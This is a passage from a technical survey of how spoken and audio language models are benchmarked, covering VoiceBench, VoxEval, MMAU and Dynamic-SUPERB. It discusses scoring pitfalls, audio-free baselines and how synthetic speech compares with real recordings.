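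Researchers check whether a model keeps the speaker's voice by taking the cosine similarity between a speaker-recognition network's vectors for the prompt and the continuation. Park and colleagues report 0.84 for real continuations, 0.41 for TWIST and 0.36 for GSLM. GSLM always speaks in the voice of its one training reader, so 0.36 is probably close to the score for two unrelated voices. Their own model, SpeechSSM, scores 0.79, mostly because a separate synthesizer receives three seconds of the prompt and copies the voice. The measure applies to the whole system, so a high score doesn't show that the language model itself encodes who is speaking.

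Tests of sentiment preservation work similarly. A model continues a prompt spoken in a happy or sad tone, a classifier labels the mood of the continuation, and the score is the share of continuations whose mood matches the prompt's. The expressive version of Spirit-LM was tested this way, with written as well as spoken prompts and continuations. The score can be no more reliable than the classifier, and a good continuation may not match the prompt's mood, since a story can turn from sad to happy for a reason. For voice and background, the listening study by Hsu and colleagues is still a more reliable check than any of these automatic scores.

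### Continuations of several minutes

A model's output has little time to go wrong in ten seconds. An earlier study cited by Park and colleagues found that people could not tell a seven-second synthetic continuation from the real one. Park and colleagues therefore took the full audiobook chapters behind LibriSpeech and cut them into passages of up to four minutes. Models continue a ten-second prompt for either four or sixteen minutes. Older models broke down within a minute, so the team repeatedly restarted them from the last three seconds of their own output.

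Perplexity failed as a measure of quality here, because the larger SpeechSSM scored slightly better than real speech over four minutes (35.5 against 37.0, converted from the logarithms in the paper). Park and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, compare each transcript with that of the real speech for fluency, coherence, logic and interest. They showed it every pair in both orders, and transcribed the real speech by machine too, so that recognition errors would affect both sides. No model won any of these comparisons, whereas the best had won 15.5% on seven-second continuations.

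Every model lost every time, so the test couldn't rank them, and the judge also compared each model with the smaller SpeechSSM. The larger SpeechSSM won 75% of those comparisons and the 7-billion-parameter TWIST won 24%. Because some models fell silent early, the team cut both transcripts to the length of the shorter one. They caution against reading much into the order of the models by these win rates.

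Two further measures follow a continuation as it goes on. For the first, listeners rate the naturalness of a five-second clip from each minute. The 1.3-billion-parameter TWIST fell from 1.96 in the first minute to 1.36 after the third, while the smaller SpeechSSM stayed at about 4.1, level with real speech. The second divides the transcript into blocks of 100 words and measures how close each block is in meaning to the prompt:

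$$\text{SC}(\ell) = \cos\big(e_{\text{prompt}},\ e_{\text{block }\ell}\big)$$

Here e is the vector that a text embedding model gives to a passage. Real speech also drifts from its opening topic, so a model's curve should be judged by whether it falls faster than the curve for real speech. Most of the older models' scores dropped sharply after about 200 words. GSLM's scores seemed to drop less, because when it failed it produced noise, which the recognizer left out of the transcript. Listeners rated its clips at about 2 out of 5 throughout.

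## Answering spoken questions: VoiceBench

Factual questions have known answers, so scoring them depends less on the judge than scoring continuations, which have no single right ending. A tester can also give a model the same question in writing and aloud, and the gap between the two scores measures how much worse the model does when the question is spoken.

### From written questions to spoken ones

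Most spoken question sets began as written ones. Nachmani, Levkovitch and colleagues (2023) prepared two sets for *Spoken Question Answering and Speech Continuation Using Spectrogram-Powered LLM*, to test whether their model Spectron had kept the knowledge of the text model inside it. Web Questions already existed as text and covers facts about named people, places and things. For Llama Questions, they had the text model LLaMA-7B write 300 questions with short answers, which they then checked. They converted both sets to speech with a single synthetic Google voice. Each question had to fit into three seconds, the length of the prompts given to the tested models.

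A speech recognizer transcribed each reply, and the reply counted as correct if the expected answer appeared anywhere in the transcript. Under this rule, a model can gain credit by naming several possible answers and lose it by wording the right answer differently. Spectron got 22.9% on Llama Questions and 6.1% on Web Questions. The 7-billion-parameter TWIST got 0.5% and 1.1%, largely because it continued the question instead of answering it.

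In *SOVA-Bench*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also converted TriviaQA, a larger set of general-knowledge questions, to speech. They used a synthesizer that imitates voices from short samples, half of them male and half female. They kept only the recordings that Whisper transcribed accurately, which left 6,840 questions. This filter removes faulty recordings, but it presumably also removes good ones that Whisper transcribes poorly, such as those with unusual names. This gives an advantage to any cascade that uses Whisper.

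Developers now also train on these sources. In *FlexiSLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their model on 140,000 spoken dialogues made from TriviaQA and Web Questions, after checking for overlap with the test questions. The model's scores are not comparable with Spectron's, because Spectron was not trained to answer questions.

### The parts of VoiceBench

Chen, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *VoiceBench*, combined seven sets to test voice assistants on more than trivia.

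| Part | Items | Speech | Average seconds | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 (subset: 199) | synthetic | 6.9 | Answer an open-ended request | GPT-4o-mini, 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | 200 | recorded | 4.8 | Answer an open-ended question | GPT-4o-mini, 1 to 5 |
| SD-QA | 553 | recorded, 11 accents | 4.7 | Answer a factual question | Two automatic checks against a reference |
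| OpenBookQA | 455 | synthetic | 18.9 | Choose A, B, C or D | A rule extracts the letter |
| MMSU | 3,074 | synthetic | 23.6 | Choose A, B, C or D | A rule extracts the letter |
| IFEval | 345 | synthetic | 11.5 | Follow instructions about the answer's form | Rules |
| AdvBench | 520 | synthetic | 4.8 | Refuse a harmful request | Search for refusal phrases |

Chen and colleagues adapted written questions for speech. They used GPT-4o to turn symbols into words, left out mathematics and coding, cut the answer options in MMSU to four and limited every recording to 30 seconds. They also removed the passages that normally come with SD-QA and contain the answers, and kept only the questions that at least one of three leading text models could answer without them.

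VoiceBench scores the written reply even if the model can speak, because some models only produce text. It therefore tests how well a model understands and answers spoken questions, but not how well it speaks.

The published overall scores are plain averages of the seven parts, with the 1-to-5 grades multiplied by 20:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{20\,(\text{Alpaca} + \text{Common}) + \text{SD-QA} + \text{OBQA} + \text{MMSU} + \text{IFEval} + \text{AdvBench}}{7}$$

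CommonEval's 200 questions thus count as much as MMSU's 3,074. A model that replied "Sorry, I cannot" to everything would get 100 on AdvBench and the lowest grade, worth 20, on each open-ended part. With zero on everything else, its overall score would be 140 / 7 = 20, compared with Moshi's actual score of 27.5.

A later version of the benchmark adds two parts, WildVoice and BBH. *Motion-Omni* (2026) shows how much one part can affect the overall score in this version. Ex-Omni scores 43.6 overall and LLaMA-Omni 41.1, although LLaMA-Omni has better grades on all three open-ended parts. Ex-Omni leads because it refuses 83% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, while LLaMA-Omni refuses only 11%. Without AdvBench, LLaMA-Omni would lead by 44.8 to 38.6.

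The two checks that VoiceBench averages for SD-QA can also disagree. Chen and colleagues ran one cascade with Llama-3.1-8B as its text model and another with GPT-4o. PANDA, an automatic answer checker, scored the Llama cascade higher, at 72.3% to 60.6%, while GPT-4o-mini scored the GPT-4o cascade higher, at 91.0% to 68.5%. Both checks are supposed to agree well with human judgments, but at least one must have ranked these two systems wrongly.

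### Accents, noise and slips of the tongue

Chen and colleagues also altered the recordings to see how much worse the answers got. They varied the speaker's speed, pitch, volume, age and accent, and simulated distance from the microphone, distortion, echo, lost data packets and background noise. Most models handled moderate changes but failed past some threshold. The speech language models did much worse when speech was below half or above one and a half times normal speed, while the Llama cascade remained stable from a quarter of normal speed to double speed.

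Changes to the words had clearer effects. GPT-4o added typical slips to the AlpacaEval requests before a synthesizer read them aloud. In a repair, for example, the speaker asks about the "nocebo" phenomenon and then corrects it to "placebo". These are the average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Type of slip | Llama cascade | Qwen2-Audio | VITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.68 | 3.89 | 3.78 |
| Repair | 4.55 | 3.49 | 2.85 |
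| Filled pause ("uh") | 4.65 | 3.36 | 2.83 |
| Mispronunciation | 4.00 | 3.11 | 2.51 |
| Grammar error | 4.62 | 3.83 | 3.61 |

Mispronunciation hurt all three the most because it can turn one word into another. Grammar errors had little effect, probably because text models are trained on writing that contains many of them.

### One question by three routes

Suppose that a tester asks "Which river flows through Baghdad?" and expects "the Tigris". The model can meet this question in three ways.

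| Route | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|
| Text in, text out | The model doesn't know the answer, or the judge misgrades it |
| Speech in, text out | The model may also hear "Belgrade" and answer "the Danube", or hear correctly but reason less well from sound |
| Speech in, speech out | The voice may also garble "Tigris" or stop too early, or the recognizer that transcribes the reply may write "tigers" |

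If S stands for the score on each route, the total loss from text to speech splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{text→text}} - S_{\text{speech→speech}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{text→text}} - S_{\text{speech→text}})}_{\text{listening}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{speech→text}} - S_{\text{speech→speech}})}_{\text{speaking}}$$

The part of the score loss that comes from listening combines the effects of misheard words and weaker reasoning. A tester can separate the two by having the model transcribe the question and then answer its own transcript. If the score recovers, the model had recognized the words but could not use them as well in spoken form.

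The speaking part includes errors made by the recognizer that transcribes the reply. Hou and colleagues measured how often the words in the transcript of a model's spoken reply differed from the text the model wrote for that reply. The rate was 4.7% for LLaMA-Omni, 10.0% for GLM-4-Voice and 25.9% for Mini-Omni2, whose speech often stopped before the end of the text.

FlexiSLM makes the effect of speech generation easier to isolate because its users can choose how many speech tokens it produces per second. When Li and colleagues halved the output rate from 12.5 to 6.25 tokens per second and kept the input unchanged, the average score fell from 72.4 to 72.3 for written replies and from 67.2 to 66.2 for spoken replies.

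### What current models lose

The best recent evidence on listening comes from *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), by a team from Nankai University and Alibaba, the company that makes Qwen. The paper's test has 354 conversations in each of ten languages. A model has to remember facts, keep to earlier instructions, stay consistent and follow corrections. OpenAI's o4-mini judges the final reply, which must meet every criterion to pass. The table gives the average pass rate over the ten languages.

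| Model | Accurate transcript | Model's own transcript | Speech | Loss from accurate transcript to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 60.9 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 60.8 | 54.4 | 8.6 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 64.0 | 58.6 | 32.4 | 31.6 |

Muse-Spark, from Meta, is the best of the three with text and by far the worst with speech. It loses 31.6 points with speech but regains 26.2 when it answers from its own transcripts of the audio, so misheard words can explain only a small part of the loss. Replacing only the earlier turns with transcripts recovers 20.1 points, and replacing only the last turn recovers 6.2. The model may have trouble retaining speech from earlier turns, but those turns also contain more audio, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

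Of the memory criteria that Qwen3.8 Omni met with a transcript, it failed 11.6% with speech. Its loss was small because gains on other criteria made up for most of these failures. Some of the changes might also appear between two runs on the same text.

To test speaking, Li and colleagues had several models answer the same spoken questions in both text and speech, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Each cell below gives the written score, then the spoken score. AlpacaEval and IFEval are graded on a five-point scale here, and the last column averages eight tests on a 100-point scale.

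| Model | Llama Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA | AlpacaEval | IFEval | SD-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 82 / 72 | 64 / 63 | 70 / 67 | 3.95 / 3.60 | 3.86 / 2.60 | 68 / 62 | 76.5 / 69.7 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 80 / 74 | 61 / 60 | 63 / 59 | 4.20 / 3.77 | 3.81 / 2.55 | 59 / 54 | 74.5 / 67.3 |
| FlexiSLM-7B | 80 / 75 | 61 / 60 | 62 / 60 | 3.84 / 3.50 | 3.22 / 2.33 | 62 / 60 | 72.4 / 67.2 |
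| Kimi-Audio-7B | 79 / 69 | 66 / 56 | 62 / 54 | 3.38 / 2.74 | 3.26 / 2.11 | 58 / 37 | 69.7 / 57.2 |

IFEval accounts for almost half of Qwen3-Omni's loss. Part of this drop may be unavoidable, because a voice can't convey capital letters or bullet points. In the factual question sets, Qwen3-Omni loses one point on Web Questions but ten on Llama Questions. Llama Questions has only 300 items, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

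A score can also vary widely with the judge and the evaluation toolkit. *Motion-Omni* lists an AlpacaEval grade of 4.49 for Qwen2.5-Omni, while Li and colleagues report 3.30.

### Speech at both ends: VoxEval

*VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) uses speech for both questions and answers. It has 13,938 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects, taken from the written test MMLU and read by six synthetic voices. Up to five solved examples, also spoken, precede each question. Whisper transcribes the model's reply, and a program searches the transcript for the answer letter.

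The team checked this procedure by listening to 30 replies. The program had extracted the right letter from 29, and the other was too fast and unclear for Whisper to transcribe correctly. However, the rule can be too lenient, as when the program took D as the answer from an incoherent reply that mentioned "Option D" in passing.

Guessing would earn 25%, yet four of the five speech language models scored less than that. GLM-4-Voice reached 37.6% with the first voice, Spirit-LM 20.8%, Moshi 12.2%, TWIST 4.8% and SpeechGPT almost zero. A score below chance usually means that the model didn't name a letter, so VoxEval measures obedience to the format as well as knowledge. Spirit-LM can take the test with any combination of text and speech:

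| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 17.8 |
| Speech | Text | 23.8 |
| Speech | Speech | 20.8 |
| Text | Speech | 1.4 |

The model scores higher on spoken questions than on written ones, but every score is below chance. The scores probably reflect how often the model named a letter in each mode, so the difference between them would not be a meaningful measure of the performance lost when questions are spoken.

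Speech synthesizers read formulas badly, so GPT-4o first rewrote each mathematical expression in words. For example, 4 ÷ (2 + 8) became "four divided by the sum of two and eight". GLM-4-Voice scored 25.7% on elementary, 25.9% on high school and 27.0% on college mathematics. It was probably guessing, since a model that could calculate should do better on the easy questions.

Text models often improve when the examples include worked solutions, but with spoken ones, GLM-4-Voice's score on high school mathematics fell to 5.2%. The team had cut the audio to its last 80 seconds, which removed some of the examples, but the score was only 7.8% with the full audio. In a smaller experiment without worked solutions, the model's score on elementary mathematics rose from 7% with no example to 25% with one. The example seems to have led the model to answer with a letter, and the longer reasoning seems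 to have led it to leave the letter out. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so these results don't show how well current models do spoken mathematics.

### Where cascades are strong

When only the words matter, a cascade can pass them to a text model that speech training has not weakened. Every cascade compared below uses Whisper as its speech recognizer.

| Test | Text model in the cascade | Cascade | Best open speech language model tested | Its score |
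|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench, overall | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.1 | DiVA | 55.7 |
| Spoken TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | Freeze-Omni | 27.3 |
| VoxEval, first voice | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | GLM-4-Voice | 37.6 |

These gaps overstate how much processing speech directly reduces performance, because the systems are built on different text models. Freeze-Omni, for example, is built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, which is weaker than GPT-4o-mini. Chen and colleagues provide a closer comparison with LLaMA-Omni, which is built on the same Llama model as their cascade.

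| | Text questions | Spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama cascade | 81.4 | 79.1 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 74.3 | 37.5 |

Further training lowered LLaMA-Omni's score by about 7 points even on text questions, and the score fell another 37 points when the questions were spoken. Recognition errors lowered the cascade's score by only about 2 points. The gap between speech model and cascade was already much smaller for OpenAI in 2024, when GPT-4o-Audio scored 86.4 and Whisper with GPT-4o scored 87.2.

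The Nankai and Alibaba results update this comparison, since a model that answers from its own transcripts works much like a cascade. Using the transcripts raises Muse-Spark's score by 26.2 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6.4, but lowers Qwen3.8 Omni's by 1.4. A cascade is therefore no longer better for every model, even when only the words matter.

Evidence is mixed on whether speech language models or cascades handle noise better. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares speech language models with cascades that use the same text models, and finds that the cascades do better in background noise. One of the speech models, Ultravox, otherwise behaves almost exactly like its cascade. But in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni beat a closely matched cascade at every noise level. Its lead in F1, a measure of word overlap with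 the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1, was largest in the heaviest noise, at 0.112. Direct access to the sound may help because Whisper makes severe errors in noisy Korean. The study tested only one speech model.

The advantage of text disappears when the answer depends on how something was said. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?*, gave their own model either text or speech. It scored higher with text on tasks about the words (70.4%, against 53.3% with speech), but higher with speech on tasks about the speech itself (50.6%, against 44.1% with text). Arora and colleagues point out that cascades also add delay, because their component systems run one after another.

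### Do synthetic questions represent real users?

Synthetic speech is cheap to produce and lets a tester change one property at a time, but it is usually cleaner and more fluent than real speech. CommonEval allows a direct comparison between the two. Its questions come from Common Voice, a collection of recordings that volunteers made on their own devices, and Chen and colleagues had a synthesizer read the same questions.

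| Model | Recorded | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama cascade | 4.04 | 4.22 |
| DiVA | 3.54 | 3.64 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 3.46 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.43 | 3.46 |
| VITA | 2.15 | 3.21 |
| Mini-Omni | 2.02 | 2.23 |

Every model does better with the synthetic voice. The ranking stays the same except that DiVA and LLaMA-Omni swap places, but a developer who tested VITA only on synthetic speech would greatly overestimate how well it serves real users. Indian and Philippine accents in real recordings also lowered scores more than synthetic Indian accents did, perhaps because synthesizers produce milder accents.

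The English conversations in the Nankai and Alibaba test give a different result. Human speakers recorded the originals, and the team made a synthetic version from the same transcripts. With the synthetic version, Muse-Spark scored 0.3 points lower and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.6 points higher, both negligible differences, but Qwen3.5 Omni scored 4.5 points lower.

The two results are compatible if a human voice is not in itself much harder to understand than a synthetic one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the CommonEval recordings to noise from personal devices. The synthetic conversations kept the original speakers' hesitations and corrections, such as "5 sticks of butter, make that 10, actually stick with 5". Most synthetic test questions lack these because they come from tidy written text. Having a synthesizer read transcripts of real conversations would partly fix this, whereas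 using a more realistic voice would not.

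## Understanding audio: MMAU and Dynamic-SUPERB

VoiceBench questions are spoken, but another group of tests gives the model a recording and a written question about it, such as how many people are talking, what mood they are in or which instrument is playing.

*MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,000 multiple-choice questions about recordings of speech, environmental sound and music. The recordings last ten seconds on average. The questions cover 27 skills, 11 for extracting information and 16 for reasoning. Arora and colleagues give "Which word appears first?" as an example of extraction. One reasoning question asks for the roles of two speakers, and the options are a voice coach and a singer, two neighbours, a surgeon and a surgical nurse, or a nurse and a doctor. Some extraction questions also need outside knowledge. For example, one asks which famous musician plays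 the instrument in the recording, and the options are Yo-Yo Ma, Jimi Hendrix, Miles Davis and Flea.

Experts wrote the questions and answers, GPT-4 added further options, and a second group of experts reviewed the result. Because an option's position can affect a model's choice, Sakshi and colleagues shuffled the options five times and took the model's most frequent choice as its answer. They set aside 1,000 questions, called test-mini, for tuning models, but many developers now report their main result on test-mini, as *AudioRSI* (2026) does.

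### 180 tasks from many laboratories

Dynamic-SUPERB covers a wide range of audio tasks. Its first version had 55 tasks, all classification. In March 2024 its organizers invited other researchers to propose more, and by July they had received over 140 proposals. Volunteer editors checked each proposal for duplication and licensing problems. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting 180 tasks, which range from recognizing speech to detecting stuttering, deepfake voices and musical chords. Each task has at least one recording and a written instruction in several wordings.

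The scoring depends on the type of task. In classification, GPT-4o decides whether a reply such as "The speaker sounds happy" matches the correct label. In regression, where the answer is a number or a structured list, GPT-4o converts the reply to the required format and marks it "N/A" if it contains no usable answer. If r is the share of such replies and M is the score on the rest, the adjusted score is

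$$M' = \begin{cases} M\,(1-r) & \text{if higher is better} \\ M/(1-r) & \text{if lower is better} \end{cases}$$

With 20% unusable replies, an F1 of 0.60 becomes 0.48, and an error rate of 30% becomes 37.5%.

For sequence generation tasks such as transcription, the usual metric applies to the model's raw reply, so any polite introduction counts as an error. This may be why the baseline cascade, Whisper followed by Llama-3.1-8B, got as many as 34% of the words wrong in a basic transcription task.

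Huang and colleagues score a model on each domain by averaging its improvement over this cascade across the domain's tasks. A single task can distort the average, because some error measures have no upper limit. When asked to count the speech sounds in clips a few seconds long, two models answered in the thousands, which ruined their scores for the whole domain of phonetics and prosody.

Two smaller collections test similar abilities. AIR-Bench combines 19 basic multiple-choice tasks with open-ended questions, and a text model grades the open-ended answers. AudioBench uses 26 existing datasets for eight tasks, including speech recognition, describing sound scenes and recognizing accents.

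### Scores in 2026

The usual human reference for MMAU is 82.2%, which eight university students scored on test-mini in 2024. The best model at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.9%. In April 2026, *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues) reported 77.4% for Qwen3-Omni, the best of eight open models. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71.8%. These last two scores may not be comparable, because Foo and colleagues used a text model to judge answers that a simple pattern search could not parse. On 185 awkwardly worded replies, the text model agreed with human markers 97.2% of the time, while the official string matching agreed only 26.0% of the time.

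Newer models have probably narrowed or closed the gap with people. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports an average score more than 25% higher than the previous generation's across 29 audio and audiovisual tests. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on speech questions from six collections, including MMAU and Dynamic-SUPERB. It scored 90.2% on tasks about the words and roughly 75% on tasks about the voice or delivery.

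Dynamic-SUPERB has no comparable headline figure, because running 180 tasks takes a lot of resources and researchers tend to use a selection. Peng and colleagues used 11 tasks, and *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used 14.

### Taking the audio away

A high score shows that a model understands audio only if the questions can't be answered without it. In an early check, Sakshi and colleagues replaced the recordings with random noise. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse, but MuLLaMa and SALMONN scored about the same as before.

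Foo and colleagues checked more thoroughly, using MMAU, MMAU-Pro and MMAR, which has 1,000 questions about clips from internet videos. They tested each of the eight models with and without the recording. For the test without it, they removed the audio instead of replacing it with silence, because even a silent recording can disturb a model's answers. They also gave the written questions to the text model that each audio model was built on. The table shows average scores on multiple-choice questions.

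| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the recording | 68.6 | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| Without it | 44.6 | 34.2 | 36.0 |
| Original text model | 37.4 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| Share of the score kept without audio | 65.1 | 60.5 | 72.1 |

The last row overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model choosing at random would keep 36% of the MMAU score. Subtracting the chance level from both MMAU scores gives a fairer figure of (44.6 − 25) / (68.6 − 25), or 45%. The same calculation gives 29% for MMAR and 42% for MMAU-Pro. These shares are still large for tests of listening.

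The wording of some MMAU questions hints at the answer. One question asks for the source of "the moo sound". Another offers a choice between a saw cutting wood, wood cutting a saw, animals making noise and people talking, so at least one option can be ruled out without listening. Stronger text models use such clues better. Without audio, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 text model scored 50.8% on MMAU, about twice the score expected from guessing, while the text model underlying the small Voxtral scored 23.0%.

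Audio training seems to make models better at answering without audio, since most of them beat their original text models when the recordings are removed. Audio Flamingo 3 is the extreme case. It scored 75.0% on MMAU with the recordings and 60.9% without them, while its text model scored 45.5%. DeSTA-2.5 ranked lower with the recordings, at 65.2%, but lost 37 points without them, falling to 28.1%, compared with a loss of 14 points for Audio Flamingo 3. Part of this difference could come from a reluctance to guess when no audio is present, which would lower a model's score without recordings regardless of how well it understands audio.

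### How much of the recording is needed

Foo and colleagues next cut every clip into two, three, four or five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece. They counted a question as needing audio if a model got it right with the full recording and wrong without any audio. They counted such a question as needing the whole recording if no single piece led the model to the right answer.

| | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro |
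|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need audio | 29.1% | 30.4% | 22.2% |
| Of these, questions that need the whole recording | 4.2% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Whole recording needed, as a share of all questions | about 1.2% | about 0.9% | about 0.9% |

The figures in the bottom rows are probably too low, because one right answer from any piece is enough to remove a question from the count. Independent random guesses on five pieces of a four-option question would include at least one right answer 76% of the time. Models' guesses aren't independent, but some of their right answers from pieces must be luck.

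Average accuracy on half a recording avoids this problem, since wrong answers count as well.

| Questions | Full recording | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, speech | 67.2 | 57.5 | 39.5 |
| MMAU, environmental sound | 72.8 | 68.3 | 47.2 |
| MMAU, music | 65.9 | 64.6 | 47.1 |
| MMAU-Pro, speech | 57.6 | 49.6 | 33.0 |
| MMAU-Pro, environmental sound | 44.5 | 43.7 | 41.6 |

Models answer music questions almost as well with half a clip as with the whole one, which is unsurprising when the question is about an instrument that plays throughout. For speech, using half a clip removes about a third of what the audio contributes. If the answer is a single word, only one half of the clip contains it, so the average over both halves has to fall. The loss therefore doesn't mean that a third of the speech questions require a model to connect distant parts of a conversation.

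### Whether harder benchmarks fix the problem

*MMAU-Pro* (2025) was the main attempt to make MMAU harder. Its 5,305 questions cover 49 skills and include recordings of up to ten minutes, comparisons between several recordings, and spatial audio, in which a listener can tell where a sound comes from. It also has open-ended questions and instructions about the form of the answer.

It is harder, with an average score of 50.0%. But models without audio still beat chance by ten points, and they keep almost the same share of their above-chance accuracy as on MMAU. On environmental sound, the recording adds only 2.9 points. On open-ended questions, the models score slightly higher without it (67.9% against 66.0%). Removing the audio lowers scores on the instruction-following items from 52.6% to 15.7%, but there are only 87 of them. Longer and more varied recordings don't make a benchmark a better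 test of audio understanding if the written question still gives away the answer.

Foo and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers test their questions on models without the audio, and that developers publish scores with and without it. Designers could go further and delete every question that several text models answer correctly. They would need to repeat this as text models improve, since a stronger model may find clues that today's models miss.

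### The words or the voice

The test used by Foo and colleagues removes the words along with the audio, so a question can pass it and still require only a transcript. Peng and colleagues judged that 36 of the 92 tasks they collected can usually be answered from the words, including seven of the ten speech tasks in MMAU. The question about two speakers' roles belongs to one of these seven, since a surgeon and a nurse can be identified by what they say.

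Results from 2024 support the same conclusion. When Sakshi and colleagues gave GPT-4o only Whisper's transcripts, it answered 68.3% of MMAU's speech questions correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 55.9% correctly from the recordings. Replacing the transcripts with an audio model's detailed descriptions raised GPT-4o's speech score by only 0.4 points, whereas better descriptions of environmental sounds raised its score on that category by 20 points.

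Peng and colleagues dropped a Dynamic-SUPERB task on detecting stress because its correct answers came from a dictionary rather than from the recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92.5% of a sample correctly using only the transcript.

To measure what the voice adds, they had a synthesizer read each transcript aloud and compared a model's accuracy on the original recording with its accuracy on the reading:

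$$S = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{synthetic reading}}$$

Both inputs are speech with nearly the same words, but the reading of the transcript lacks the original voice, delivery and background. A female voice and a male voice each read every transcript once. A model asked for the speaker's gender would be right about one reading and wrong about the other, so it would score 50%.

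The next table separates properties of a whole recording, such as the speaker's age or emotion, from details within it, such as which word the speaker stressed. The scores for synthetic readings are derived from the published values of S.

| Model | Words | Whole recording: original | Whole recording: synthetic | Details: original | Details: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 76.9 | 46.7 | 36.9 | 33.5 | 30.4 |
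| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 83.4 | 56.7 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| The same, after extra training | 83.7 | 69.5 | 39.2 | 78.4 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 75.3 | 47.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 |

On properties such as age and emotion, the average open model does no better with the real voice than Gemini does with a synthetic one. The open models also gain less when the recording is added to a written transcript, about 8 points compared with 24 for Gemini. The results on details come almost entirely from MMSU, a set of speech questions that is different from the part of VoiceBench with the same name.

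A model can score low even when the sound has reached it. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Google's Gemma-4 12B to tell which of two stretches of speech was higher in pitch. The classifier was right up to 97.9% of the time. When asked directly, the model was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples and told where each stretch began and ended.

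The extra training in the table used 219 hours of audio and more than doubled Qwen2.5-Omni's score on details. S rose from 1.8 to 38.9 points, so the model did make more use of the sound. But the training questions copied the format of 34 of the test tasks. On seven emotion and sarcasm tasks with other formats, the same kind of training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average by 4.3 points and lowered Gemma's by 4.1, so some of the improvement is probably specific to the test.

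### Cascades on speaker and emotion tasks

In Dynamic-SUPERB, no model beat the baseline cascade overall in speech recognition or in understanding spoken language, but every model beat it in the speaker and paralinguistic domains. That advantage was uneven across individual tasks in 2024.

| Model | Identify the speaker's intent | Identify the emotion | Same speaker or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 36.5 | 12.5 | 45.0 |
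| Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct | 26.0 | 75.8 | 51.0 |
| WavLLM | 28.0 | 12.1 | 49.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 5.5 | 12.5 | 51.0 |

The emotion recordings come from RAVDESS, in which actors speak the same two sentences in eight emotional states, so the transcript gives no clue to the emotion. The cascade scored 12.5%, which is chance level. WavLLM and SALMONN scored no higher, although they received the audio itself. None of the models could reliably tell whether two clips had the same speaker. Direct access to the audio makes these tasks possible, but a model also has to learn to use it.

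Emotion tests based on ordinary conversation are harder to interpret, because people often put their feelings into words. A cascade can label "I am so happy" correctly from the transcript alone, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model uses the speaker's tone.

### A negative correlation from six models

Arora and colleagues found that models that did better on VoiceBench tended to do worse on MMAU. They attribute this to VoiceBench's focus on the content of speech and MMAU's wider range of tasks, and conclude that no single benchmark is enough.

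The comparison used public results for six models on 3 October 2025. Arora and colleagues give neither the size of the correlation nor the names of the models. Six models are too few to show much. If two benchmarks had no relationship, about half of all samples would still produce a negative correlation. A coefficient of −0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to +0.52, and only a value beyond −0.81 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The overall VoiceBench score also depends heavily on how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is unrelated to understanding audio.

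The later results from Peng and colleagues don't suggest a general trade-off, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scores above the open-model average on both words and voice. But a model can match the average on one and fall well below it on the other. Gemma-4 12B scored 78.3% on tasks about words, slightly above the open-model average, but was 12 points below average on tasks about the speaker, emotion or setting. This supports the advice to use more than one benchmark much better than the correlation does.

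## Manner, delay and turn-taking: S2S-Arena and Full-Duplex-Bench

MMAU and Dynamic-SUPERB test whether a model notices how something was said. A model that speaks must also make its reply sound right and start it at the right moment. A transcript doesn't record sound or timing, so the tests in this section use the audio.

### Comparing two spoken replies

In *S2S-Arena*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,243 spoken instructions at four levels, according to where the tone of voice matters.

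| Level | Tone matters in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither | A user asks what might be causing a headache |
| 2 | the instruction | A child asks how to plan a rainy day, and the advice should suit a child |
| 3 | the reply | A user asks for a tongue twister at three different speeds |
| 4 | both | A cheerful user asks for a message in Chinese, and the translation should sound cheerful too |

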